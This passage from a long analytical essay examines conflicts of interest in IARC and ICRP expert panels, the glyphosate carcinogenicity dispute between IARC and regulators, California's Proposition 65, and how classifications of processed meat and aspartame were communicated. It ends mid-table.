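A scientist can also be strongly attached to a conclusion without being paid for it. The radiofrequency panel considered two papers with conflicting findings on whether brain tumours tended to grow where a mobile phone's radiation was strongest. Both papers came from Interphone, an international study of mobile phones and brain tumours. Panel member Maria Blettner was an author of the paper that found no such pattern. Another member, Elisabeth Cardis, was a lead author of a third Interphone paper, which linked phones to tumours of the nerve for hearing and balance.

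The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the panel's summary cited a study of alachlor and nasal tumours in rats by one member, Mary Beth Genter, and a laboratory study of vinclozolin by another, Stefano Lorenzetti. Neither paper seems to have changed a classification. Alachlor also caused stomach tumours in rats and lung tumours in mice, so the animal evidence would have been sufficient without Genter's study. Lorenzetti's paper concerned mechanism, and under IARC's table vinclozolin would have been in Group 2B even if the mechanistic evidence had been inadequate.

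WHO invites experts partly for their opinions, so it does not treat a scientific opinion as a conflict in itself. It does see a conflict when an expert leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question, because that person would be expected to defend that position.

Critics of IARC think this misses a common source of bias. A group that included the epidemiologists Joseph McLaughlin and Paolo Boffetta accused panel members of "careerism", arguing that many stood to gain prestige and future funding by promoting their own results. Wild and Cogliano (2011) responded for IARC, where Christopher Wild was then director, in *A plea on behalf of expert evaluation and the experts involved*. They argued that most senior scientists owe their reputations to work on many topics, so they depend less on any one result.

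Erren (2011) was not persuaded, pointing out in *IARC's plea for traditional ‘expert’ working groups* that IARC selects most members because they have worked on the agent under review. The Preamble now says that the overwhelming majority of members are committed to evaluating the evidence objectively, but it cites Wild and Cogliano for this, so the assurance comes from IARC's own leadership.

IARC's main safeguard is to have people unconnected with a study check its summary and lead the discussion. This stops authors from controlling how the panel first hears about their work, but they can still draft the summary if someone else reviews it, defend the study in discussion, and help decide the rating that depends on it. The rule also does nothing about a member whose earlier results the study contradicts, who may be just as biased against it.

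Under a stricter rule, authors would answer questions about their studies and then leave while the other members rate that stream of evidence. This would work for an agent studied by dozens of research groups, but for a rarely studied pesticide it could remove the few people who understand the experiments. IARC could also appoint more experts in study methods who have never worked on the agent, which the Preamble already allows.

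IARC has sometimes refused people because of their opinions. In 2010 it turned down Alexander Lerchl, a German biologist, for the radiofrequency panel. In its letter, quoted in Microwave News' *Lerchl's Unattainable Prize*, IARC noted that about half of his recent publications on the subject were criticisms of studies suggesting harm. It felt that he would not contribute to "a balanced search for consensus". Finding flaws in studies is a large part of a Working Group's job. Refusing a persistent critic while accepting the scientists who ran the disputed studies is hard to justify, unless the critic has shown that no evidence would change his mind.

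### ICRP's standing membership

IARC convenes a new panel for each volume, but ICRP's Main Commission and four committees are permanent. Their members are elected for four-year terms, according to ICRP. They are volunteers, so most presumably depend on an outside employer for their income. Some of the secretariat's staff are on loan from other organisations.

ICRP benefits from being a permanent body because its limits depend on a long chain of calculations, and people who understood the previous edition can keep the next one consistent with it. An IARC panel can start afresh because it only has to apply the Preamble to one group of agents.

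The usual complaint is that ICRP picks its new members from within the radiation-protection profession. That profession could be biased toward either looser or stricter rules. Some people in the profession work for hospitals or nuclear companies, which would save money under looser rules. Others advise on or enforce the rules, and would have more work under stricter ones. People who have spent their careers within one system may also be slow to question its assumptions, whoever pays them.

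ICRP can reply that it needs specialists to estimate doses and risks, that its task groups bring in outsiders, and that anyone can comment on most of its drafts. This is a good answer on the science but a weaker one on where to set the limits, which is not a purely technical question. Workers can comment on the limits during public consultation, but the Main Commission still decides them.

### Accusations from both sides

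Critics have accused IARC of bias both for and against industry. In 2002 James Huff, an American government scientist, argued that IARC's managers were choosing people sympathetic to industry. That year Lorenzo Tomatis, who had launched the Monographs thirty years earlier, also criticised the programme's changing attitude to public health.

Huff counted the people who attended meetings for volumes 62 to 80. Hazards, a British magazine on workplace health, reports the results:

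| Huff's description | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with industry | 83 | 32% |
| Aligned with public health | 76 | 29% |
| Unknown | 99 | 38% |

The first two groups are almost the same size, and the people Huff could not place outnumber either of them. Huff also assigned people to the groups himself, and counting them does not show how anyone voted. His more convincing point was that Observers had no vote but took a full part in discussions. IARC's rules are now much tighter. Cogliano and colleagues described the Invited Specialist category two years after Huff's article, and Observers now need a chair's invitation to speak.

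Criticism from the public-health side has continued with *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies* (Landrigan, Straif and colleagues, 2025), which objects to how an IARC panel treated research on the sweetener aspartame. The Ramazzini Institute, an Italian laboratory, had found tumours in rats and mice. Most of the panel had serious doubts about how the institute designed and reported the studies, and rated the animal evidence "limited". A minority disagreed. The human evidence was also limited, so a rating of "sufficient" for the animal evidence would have moved aspartame from Group 2B to Group 2A.

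Landrigan and colleagues call the panel's assessment superficial and suggest that something other than the science may have influenced it, but they give no evidence of what that was. They sit on the institute's scientific advisory board, so they have an interest in the reputation of its studies. One of them, Kurt Straif, used to run the Monographs programme.

Industry's main complaint is that IARC guards against only one kind of bias. The American Chemistry Council objects that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to Observer status. It argues that scientists at non-profit groups and government agencies may also distort evidence, for a cause they consider righteous, which it calls "white hat bias". The council is wrong about who can be a member, since the 2025 pesticide panel included scientists from French and Californian government agencies. Council staff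 were also present for the debate over the rules, as Observers at the meeting that drafted recommendations for the current Preamble (IARC, *List of Participants*, 2018).

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer writing for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, claims in *IARC's Precautionary Science* that people with ties to environmental campaigns and lawsuits dominate the panels because IARC concentrates on excluding anyone with ties to industry. WHO's form covers both sides, including unpaid advocacy posts and testimony for any organisation. For example, IARC's list included de Seze's report for a plaintiff's lawyer, but he kept his seat. Because the forms are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether IARC treats a campaign group's adviser as strictly as a company's.

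Defenders of IARC see the attacks on it as a product of conflicts of interest. Infante, in *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, argues that experts without such conflicts should settle scientific disputes. Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), in *IARC Monographs: 40 Years of Evaluating Carcinogenic Hazards to Humans*, found the accusations of bias unconvincing and said that disagreement with some classifications did not prove that the process had failed. The paper's 124 authors include Huff. Many of them had served on Working Groups, so they knew the process well but were partly judging their own work. Neil Pearce later led a subgroup at the 2025 pesticide meeting.

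Excluding company employees from the vote seems right even if other people are biased too. A classification can reduce a company's sales, which may put its employees' jobs at risk. A campaigner's attachment to a cause can be just as strong, but it is harder to define and measure, and a rule against strong opinions would exclude many of the best-informed scientists. Company research can still count as evidence, as the industry studies of DINP did, even when the people who paid for it have no vote.

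Outsiders cannot compare members' votes with their funding and affiliations, because IARC does not publish how individual members vote. This makes the accusations hard to prove or dismiss, including those that both sides made in the dispute over glyphosate. IARC could release anonymous totals for members with and without declared interests, but on a panel of 22 that might reveal who voted which way.

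## The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is probably the world's most heavily used weedkiller. It blocks an enzyme that plants need and mammals lack, so toxicologists long considered it one of the safer pesticides. According to IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), American use rose from less than 4,000 tonnes in 1987 to more than 80,000 in 2007. Much of the growth came after 1996, when farmers began planting crops engineered to survive glyphosate.

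In March 2015 an IARC Working Group classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Regulators in Europe and the United States then reviewed much of the same evidence and concluded that it probably was not. Outsiders can trace this disagreement unusually closely because emails and testimony that would normally stay private became public through lawsuits against Monsanto, the maker of Roundup and now part of Bayer.

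### The 2015 evaluation

IARC (2015) describes a panel of 17 experts from 11 countries who evaluated five pesticides in one meeting. For glyphosate they started with about 1,000 publications and other sources, and the finished monograph cites 269.

| Evidence stream | Rating | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in humans | Limited | More non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, among people who had used glyphosate |
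| Cancer in animals | Sufficient | Kidney tumours in one study of male mice and blood vessel tumours in another |
| Mechanism | Strong | Damage to DNA, and oxidative stress |

Under the 2006 Preamble, then in force, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence normally put an agent in Group 2A before the panel considered the mechanism. Slides by an IARC scientist, Guyton (2017), in *Glyphosate Harmless Tool or Sneaky Poison*, show that panels graded mechanistic evidence as weak, moderate or strong and asked whether the mechanism could operate in people. The glyphosate panel thought it could, but cited the mechanism only as support because the human and animal ratings were already enough for 2A.

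### The agencies that disagreed

Three other bodies published contrary findings within 18 months: the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union; the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a panel that WHO runs with the UN's food agency; and the EPA, the US pesticide regulator.

| Body | Date | Conclusion on glyphosate | Exposure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
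| IARC | March 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Any |
| EFSA | October 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | Any |
| JMPR | May 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet | Residues in food |
| EPA | September 2016 | Not likely to be carcinogenic at doses relevant to its risk assessment | Mainly residues in food and drink |

IARC's finding about hazard is largely compatible with JMPR's finding about risk. A chemical could cause lymphoma in farmers who spray it for decades and still not harm people who eat traces of it in bread.

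The distinction between hazard and risk cannot explain the disagreement with EFSA, which also made a finding about hazard. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazards without estimating exposure, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify a cancer classification. Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan have reached conclusions similar to the EPA's. At least some of these bodies must therefore have read the evidence differently from IARC.

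### Lymphoma in farmers

Most of the human evidence in 2015 came from case–control studies of pesticide use. An American analysis that pooled several of these studies found that glyphosate users had about twice the odds of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, after adjustment for other pesticides. Two Swedish studies also found increases, but after adjustment for other pesticides, the results could have been due to chance. A Canadian study found an increase only among people who used glyphosate on more than two days a year, and it did not adjust for other pesticides. A small French study found no increase.

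The main evidence on the other side was the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed more than 50,000 farmers and other pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina since the 1990s. Participants report their pesticide use before they fall ill, so a cancer diagnosis cannot distort what they remember. The study's first glyphosate analysis, in 2005, found no clear increase in lymphoma.

German officials, who prepared the assessment that EFSA relied on, called this the most powerful study. IARC disagreed, saying the follow-up was too short. In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, Portier, Armstrong and colleagues report a median follow-up of 6.7 years and only 92 lymphomas, compared with 650 in the pooled American analysis. They also object that the German assessment dismissed every case–control study as unreliable, sometimes for failing to collect information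 that the researchers had in fact collected.

A published meta-analysis had put the relative risk at 1.5, but the panel noticed that the analysis had not used the most fully adjusted Swedish results. When the panel recalculated the estimate with those results, it fell to 1.3, and the lower end of its confidence interval was only just above 1. This correction weakened the case against glyphosate, which makes it less likely that the panel was simply looking for a cancer link.

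IARC's objection to the Agricultural Health Study is much weaker since Andreotti and colleagues published an update in 2018 with 575 cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. People in the top quarter of glyphosate use had a slightly lower rate of lymphoma than people who had never used it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But more than a third of the participants had not completed the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use, and errors in those estimates can hide a real effect.

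Later analyses that include this update do not agree with each other:

- Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined results for the most heavily exposed people in each study and found a 41% increase. From the Agricultural Health Study they took the result for exposure at least 20 years earlier, which was a relative risk of 1.12 instead of 0.87.
- Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled records of more than 300,000 farmers and farm workers in France, Norway and the United States. They found no overall increase, but a possible one in the most common subtype, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma.
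- Pahwa and colleagues (2019) pooled the American and Canadian case–control studies. After adjustment for other pesticides, the increase among all users was small and uncertain, but it was larger among those who used glyphosate on more than two days a year.

| Study | Who is compared with non-users | Relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled American case–control studies | All users | 2.1 | 1.1–4.0 |
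| First Swedish study | All users | 1.85 | 0.55–6.2 |
| Second Swedish study | All users | 1.51 | 0.77–2.94 |
| French study | All users | 1.0 | 0.5–2.2 |
| Agricultural Health Study, 2005 | All users | 1.1 | 0.7–1.9 |
| IARC's combined estimate, 2015 | All users | 1.3 | 1.03–1.65 |
| Agricultural Health Study, 2018 | Top quarter of users | 0.87 | 0.64–1.20 |
| Zhang, 2019 | Most heavily exposed | 1.41 | 1.13–1.75 |
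| Leon, 2019 | All users | 0.95 | 0.77–1.18 |
| Pahwa, 2019 | All users | 1.13 | 0.84–1.51 |
| Pahwa, 2019 | Users on more than two days a year | 1.73 | 1.02–2.94 |

The human evidence is weaker now than it looked in 2015, although a panel could still reasonably call it limited. About 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma at some point. If Zhang's estimate is right, heavy use would raise that to a little under 3%.

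### Tumours in mice

The panel's "sufficient" rating for animals depended mainly on two studies that each fed glyphosate to groups of about 50 male mice for two years. The figures are the number of mice in each group that had the tumour.

| Tumour | No glyphosate | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tubule tumours | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Haemangiosarcoma, a blood vessel cancer | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

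IARC used a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and both results were statistically significant. EFSA emphasised pairwise tests, which compare one dosed group with the undosed mice, and neither was significant.

The blood vessel tumours show how the same data can give both answers. Suppose glyphosate has no effect and four of the 200 mice get the tumour. The chance that all four are in the high-dose group is about 1 in 280, so a trend test finds strong evidence of an effect. (IARC reports a chance below 1 in 1,000 because it uses the usual formula, which is only approximate when tumours are this rare.) A pairwise test ignores the two middle groups. If four of the remaining 100 mice get the tumour, the chance that all four are in the high-dose group is about 1 in 17, which just misses the usual cut-off of 1 in 20.

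Portier and colleagues argue that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours and that the guidelines EFSA cited recommend them. This seems right, since a pairwise test uses data from only half the mice. But pathologists examine dozens of organs in both sexes, so even a harmless chemical will produce some significant trends by chance. The two studies pointed to different tumours, and neither found a significant increase in females.

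EFSA also argued that the tumour rates were within the range of historical controls, meaning undosed mice in earlier experiments. Such comparisons can reveal a chance result, such as unusually few tumours in one study's undosed mice. They work best with mice of the same strain from the same laboratory and period. Portier and colleagues found that only one of the mouse studies used the same strain as EFSA's historical data, and that study appeared more than ten years after the data. IARC cited different historical data, in which only 1 of 725 male mice had a kidney tumour.

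A further objection was that tumours appeared only at very high doses. In the kidney study, glyphosate made up 3% of the high-dose mice's food, and these mice weighed less than the others. Portier and colleagues reply that slight weight loss does not show that a dose was toxic enough to cause tumours by itself.

The EPA had already struggled to interpret the kidney tumours. Its scientists originally counted none in the undosed mice, and in 1985 they classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen. The EPA asked for more slides and then for a second group of pathologists, who found a tumour in one undosed mouse. This made the trend weaker, but it was still significant. In 1991 the EPA moved glyphosate to its category for chemicals with evidence that they do not cause cancer.

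IARC's rules allowed the "sufficient" rating because two independent studies were enough. The panel also noted benign tumours in rats. Still, the rating depended heavily on seven high-dose mice, and a panel that wanted to see the same tumour in both studies could have chosen "limited".

### Damage to DNA

IARC and the EPA disagreed most about genotoxicity, or damage to genes. IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate causes it, while the EPA found no convincing evidence that glyphosate causes mutations in animals that swallow it.

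In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the laboratory tests that each agency cited, separating those that companies had commissioned for regulators from those published in journals.

| Substance tested | Source | Tests | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | Companies | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| Pure glyphosate | Published literature | 52 | 35 | 67% |
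| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | Companies | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | Published literature | 65 | 49 | 75% |

The EPA relied mostly on the company tests and IARC mostly on the published ones. The EPA's analysis included only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables.

The kinds of test the companies used explain part of this gap, which looks like evidence that they hid or avoided bad results. More than half of their tests were for mutations in bacteria, which IARC agrees glyphosate generally does not cause. Academic researchers ran nearly all the tests for direct damage to DNA, such as broken strands. But the choice of test cannot explain the whole gap, because 44 of the companies' 95 tests did not use bacteria and only one of the 95 was positive.

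Selective publication probably explains some of the rest. An academic who finds no DNA damage may struggle to publish the result, whereas a company must give regulators the tests they require whatever the result. But companies also choose the laboratory and have good reason to prefer methods that rarely give positive results. Benbrook's count cannot separate these effects, and it gives careful and poor experiments equal weight.

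IARC also gave considerable weight to studies of exposed people. Researchers in Colombia took blood from villagers before and after aircraft sprayed glyphosate nearby, in some places to destroy coca crops. Signs of chromosome damage increased in three of four areas. This evidence is valuable because it comes from people, but the researchers considered the damage small and apparently temporary.

### Pure glyphosate and commercial weedkillers

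People spray glyphosate in commercial products that also contain surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help it get into leaves. These may be toxic themselves or change how the body absorbs glyphosate. According to a poster by Guyton (2018), IARC's evidence on human cancer came from studies of commercial products, its evidence on animal cancer came from studies of pure glyphosate, and its evidence on mechanism came from studies of both. The EPA based its conclusion mostly on studies of pure glyphosate.

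If a surfactant caused the lymphomas, the human studies would be evidence against Roundup but not against glyphosate. IARC rejects this explanation because studies of different products in different countries found similar results, and because pure glyphosate also caused tumours in mice and damaged DNA. Many of those products contained the same surfactant, polyethoxylated tallowamine, which weakens the first argument. Still, people who spray Roundup are exposed to the whole mixture, so a regulator who tests only pure glyphosate may miss a danger.

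Benbrook also criticises the EPA for concentrating on residues in food. A worker who uses a backpack sprayer or has a leaking hose can get far more glyphosate on the skin than a farmer in a closed tractor cab, and far more than a consumer takes in from food. The EPA's finding should therefore be more reassuring to consumers than to these workers.

### Charges against the panel

In June 2017 Reuters reported that the panel's chair, Aaron Blair, had known about unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study. Blair, an epidemiologist at the US National Cancer Institute, was one of the study's researchers. The results showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma, and Blair testified in a lawsuit that they would have made a 2A classification less likely. IARC replied that its panels do not consider unpublished research.

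The rule worked as intended. Without it, chairs could bring in results that nobody else had been able to check, whether for or against a finding of carcinogenicity. But the rule also let a panel give a global verdict while its chair knew that important contrary evidence was on the way. The sensible remedy would have been a quick second look once the update was out. The 2015 classification still stands nine years after the update first appeared online.

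Reuters made another accusation that October, after comparing a draft of the chapter on animal studies with the published version. According to a summary by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends crop biotechnology, Reuters found ten changes, each of which removed a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate caused tumours or replaced it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters could not find out who made the changes.

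IARC replied that panels revise their drafts during the meeting. It said most of the changes concerned a 2015 review by Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, and that the panel had declined to repeat conclusions it could not check. This is plausible, because the panel explained at length in the published monograph why it set that review aside. But IARC keeps its drafts and deliberations secret, so it could not prove its account by showing how the text had changed.

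Robert Tarone, a retired National Cancer Institute statistician, also raised the review by Greim and colleagues in a complaint. Kabat (2022), in *Crucial misrepresentations about glyphosate continue to threaten agriculture*, quotes Tarone's claim that "completely exculpatory rodent tumor evidence had to be excluded" for the panel to reach its rating. The review described seven company studies of mice and rats that had not previously been public. The panel did not evaluate them because the review and its online tables left out details such as how many animals survived and how pathologists had examined them.

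The excluded mouse studies were not "completely exculpatory." One reported significantly more lymphomas in both sexes at the highest dose, and another reported rising trends in lymphoma and lung cancer in male mice. The four excluded rat studies, however, found no significant increases, and they might have made some panel members more doubtful. Tarone had a better point about the studies the panel did use, which was that the absence of an effect in female mice deserved more weight.

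Christopher Portier, a former American government scientist, attracted the most personal criticism. He had chaired the advisory group that helped choose IARC's priorities in 2014. IARC classed him as an Invited Specialist at the glyphosate meeting because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Within weeks of the meeting he agreed to advise a law firm that was preparing to sue Monsanto. He testified in 2017 that lawyers had paid him about $160,000.

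Portier had no vote, so this does not show that he changed the classification. But he became one of IARC's most active defenders, and regulators who read his letters would have wanted to know about the payments from the start. IARC's rules mainly cover what experts do before and during a meeting, so they offered little protection against this.

### Interests on both sides

Portier was the lead author of the commentary against EFSA. Several of its 94 authors had served on the 2015 panel and were defending their own decision. Lennart Hardell was an author of the Swedish lymphoma studies, and Elisabete Weiderpass became IARC's director in 2019. Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto. His counts are still useful because he lists the tests and anyone can check them, but his interpretation needs more caution.

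Monsanto paid a consultancy, Intertek, to convene experts for a rebuttal. *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016) calls them "four independent expert panels" and reports their conclusion that glyphosate was not a carcinogen. Most of the experts had previously consulted or worked for Monsanto, and documents from the lawsuits showed that a Monsanto scientist had edited drafts. In 2018 the journal issued an expression of concern because the papers had not fully disclosed the company's role.

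JMPR faced similar questions. Alan Boobis, who chaired its 2016 meeting, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute. The institute had accepted about $1 million from Monsanto and a pesticide trade association in 2012. Boobis denied that this had influenced him.

Financial interests therefore cannot settle which side is right, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. IARC's evidence was easier to check than EFSA's. Portier and colleagues complain that the German assessment behind EFSA's conclusion listed no authors and had nearly all its references blacked out, including those to published papers.

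### Evidence since 2015

In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a review by Williams, Kroes and Munro, influential since 2000, that had found Roundup posed no health risk to people. The editor objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies and that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without credit. The retraction damages the credibility of Monsanto and of anyone who relied on the review, but it does not affect the underlying experiments, which regulators hold separately.

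The Ramazzini Institute, the Italian laboratory in the dispute over aspartame, also published a rat study in 2025. Its researchers gave rats pure glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers, starting before birth and continuing for two years. The lowest daily dose, 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, was the amount the EU considers safe for people to consume every day. The researchers reported more tumours in several organs, including leukaemia in young rats.

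If other laboratories confirmed this result, it would be much more worrying than the mouse tumours, which appeared mostly at doses at least 2,000 times higher. But earlier rat studies used far higher doses than the institute did and found no convincing increase in malignant tumours. The difference might be due to exposure before birth, chance, or the institute's methods, which many scientists already distrusted. Two of Portier's co-authors worked at the institute's research centre.

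The newest documents are three November analyses from the US National Institutes of Health that have not yet been peer reviewed. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides, describes them in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Gillam, who has written two books critical of Monsanto, reports in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (2026) that experts think the findings undermine the EPA's position.

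In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, Health Nerd (2026) replies that the documents contain no new data and support at most a weak link to cancer. The documents also come from a department led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who campaigned against glyphosate for years and helped represent a man who sued Monsanto. A new analysis of old data can be useful if it corrects a mistake, but it should not count as another independent study.

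The EPA is also reconsidering whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out its finding that glyphosate was not likely to do so, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. Aidala (2026), in *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, reports that on 25 August the EPA opened its search of the published research to public comment. A month later, officials said the EPA and Kennedy's department would work together on a wider review, according to Gillam (2026), in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

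IARC has good reason to re-evaluate glyphosate, given the updated Agricultural Health Study and new animal research, but its usual procedure is too slow to settle the dispute soon.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

IARC's classification encouraged thousands of Americans with lymphoma to sue Monsanto. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, argued in a Missouri court that its label should have warned him about cancer. A jury awarded him $1.25 million.

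The US Supreme Court overturned that result by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. Federal law bars states from imposing pesticide label requirements that differ from federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change it without permission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a state jury could not punish the company for using the label that federal law required.

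Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Neil Gorsuch, disagreed. Federal law also prohibits "misbranding", which includes leaving out a necessary warning, and Jackson argued that a label could break this rule even after the EPA had approved it. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports one of her examples: the EPA had fined Monsanto over a Roundup label the agency had approved, because the label did not warn adequately about leaks.

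Neither opinion decides whether glyphosate causes cancer. OPB's *Supreme Court heard case on how to label risks* (2026) explained in April that the justices would consider only who controls the label. Hjelmaas expects the ruling to end most of the Roundup cases, since failure to warn was the plaintiffs' main argument. The ruling also makes the EPA's current review more important, because a jury that agrees with IARC can no longer require a warning that the EPA has not required.

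### Rules and judgments

IARC's rules explain several of the differences. They excluded company studies that lacked detail and the newer results from the Agricultural Health Study. They also required the panel to assess whether glyphosate could cause cancer at any exposure, whereas the EPA and JMPR looked mainly at exposure through food.

Even with the same data, the two sides would still have disagreed about the mice. EFSA had five rodent studies that IARC's panel had not evaluated. When Portier and colleagues read the German description of those studies, they found significant trends for kidney tumours in two, for lymphoma in two and for blood vessel tumours in one. EFSA considered the same results and dismissed them. They disagreed about which statistical test to trust and how much weight to give a few extra tumours at a high dose.

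The final category depended less on these judgments than either side implies. This table shows what the category would have been under the 2006 rules and the current ones if the panel had given lower ratings.

| Change to the 2015 ratings | Group under the 2006 rules | Group under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2A | 2A |
| Human evidence inadequate | 2A possible, because of the mechanism | 2A |
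| Animal evidence limited | Usually 2B | 2A |
| Mechanistic evidence weak | 2A | 2A |
| Human evidence inadequate and animal evidence limited | 3 or 2B | 2B |

Blair's unpublished results might have lowered the human rating, but the panel could still have chosen 2A. The animal rating mattered more in 2015. Under the current rules, glyphosate would stay in 2A if a panel lowered any one of the three ratings. It could move to Group 1 if a panel decided that studies like the Colombian one provided strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people.

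More openness would help with some of this. EFSA could have published the company studies in full, and IARC could have released its drafts after the monograph came out. But neither step would settle how a panel should interpret four tumours in 50 mice. IARC and the regulators would have to agree, before a review, on which statistical test to use, how to adjust for the number of tumour types examined, and when historical controls can overrule a result. That would prevent either side from choosing its method after seeing which mice had tumours.

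## How classifications are read, used and resisted

IARC gives no policy advice with its classifications, but regulators, lawyers and journalists use them. IARC's *The United-States experience*, written to show the benefits of American membership, reports that 2,386 documents from US public bodies and think tanks cited its work between 2005 and 2026, about 1,530 of them from government bodies. The EPA consults the Monographs when it assesses air pollutants and contaminants in drinking water. The Food and Drug Administration cites them to explain its limits on nitrosamines, impurities in some medicines.

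IARC also credits its move of diesel exhaust to Group 1 with tightening limits on diesel fumes in American mines. That looks doubtful, because the move came in 2012 and the mines' final limit had taken effect in 2008. IARC's 1988 classification of diesel exhaust in Group 2A is more likely to have played a part.

In all these cases, officials read a classification and then decided what to do about it. California's law gives them much less choice.

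### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, and must not knowingly release it into sources of drinking water.

The law incorporates IARC's classifications by reference. The state's list must include substances identified in a section of its Labor Code, which refers to the human and animal carcinogens on IARC's list. Under the state's rules, this covers agents in Groups 1 and 2A, and agents in Group 2B if the evidence in animals is sufficient. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment checks that IARC made the classification but does not reassess the evidence. Businesses have a year after the listing to start giving warnings.

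A panel's rating for one stream of evidence can therefore have legal effects even when it doesn't change the group. BBzP and DBP are both in Group 2B, but BBzP qualifies for California's cancer list because its animal evidence was rated sufficient, while DBP does not qualify by this route because its animal evidence was rated limited. (Both were already listed for reproductive harm.) The animal evidence for the sweetener aspartame was also rated less than sufficient, so a different judgment of the Ramazzini Institute's studies would have qualified it for the cancer list.

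Dose becomes relevant only after a chemical is on the list. A business need not warn if the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime. To help businesses apply this test, California publishes safe levels for many chemicals, which requires the kind of extrapolation that IARC refuses to make. It set the level for glyphosate at 1,100 micrograms a day. The test is very strict. Under ICRP's coefficients, a lifetime at the public dose limit carries a detriment more than 400 times California's threshold. But exceeding California's level only triggers a warning, whereas ICRP's limit is a ceiling.

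The business has to prove that the exposure is low enough. Anyone can sue over a missing warning, penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and a private plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty. A label costs almost nothing by comparison, so many businesses warn without working out the exposure. Shoppers then see similar warnings on products with very different risks.

Monsanto argued in the state courts that California had handed its lawmaking power to a foreign body that was not accountable to anyone in the state. A court of appeal rejected this in 2018, reasoning that the voters had made the policy decision themselves. In 2023, however, the federal Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that California could not force companies to print a cancer warning for glyphosate, because the science was disputed and the warning was not purely factual. Glyphosate remained on the list, but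 the listing lost most of its practical effect.

California has also used IARC's work to remove a warning. Roasting coffee produces acrylamide, which is listed under Proposition 65, and in 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers. The state exempted coffee the following year, relying partly on an IARC panel that had found no convincing evidence that coffee causes cancer. Group 3 has no status under Proposition 65, but the review behind a Group 3 classification can still help an industry.

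### Processed meat and tobacco

In October 2015 a Working Group placed processed meat in Group 1, on sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer, and red meat in Group 2A, on limited evidence. Many newspapers reported that bacon and sausages now ranked alongside cigarettes.

IARC had tried to prevent this. It published questions and answers with the result, explaining that being in the same group did not mean being equally dangerous, and it quoted the Global Burden of Disease project's estimates of cancer deaths.

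| Cause | Estimated cancer deaths worldwide each year |
|---|---|
| Diets high in processed meat | 34,000 |
| Air pollution | More than 200,000 |
| Alcohol | 600,000 |
| Tobacco smoking | About 1 million |

Tobacco caused roughly 30 times as many cancer deaths as processed meat. But these totals do not measure potency either, because they also depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, and how much.

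Comparing the risks to individuals is more useful. In its summary, the panel estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day, about two slices of ham, raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. If 4% of people would otherwise get the disease at some point, an 18% increase would bring the figure to about 4.7%, or seven more people in every 1,000. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as non-smokers, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

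Three days after the announcement, WHO explained that it was not asking people to stop eating processed meat. By then most people had probably heard only which group processed meat had been put in. IARC's rules would have allowed it to lead with the 18% figure and the number of extra cases instead.

### Aspartame and two findings on one day

For aspartame, by contrast, IARC published its classification on 14 July 2023 together with a risk assessment by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a panel that WHO runs with the UN's food agency.

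| | IARC | JECFA |
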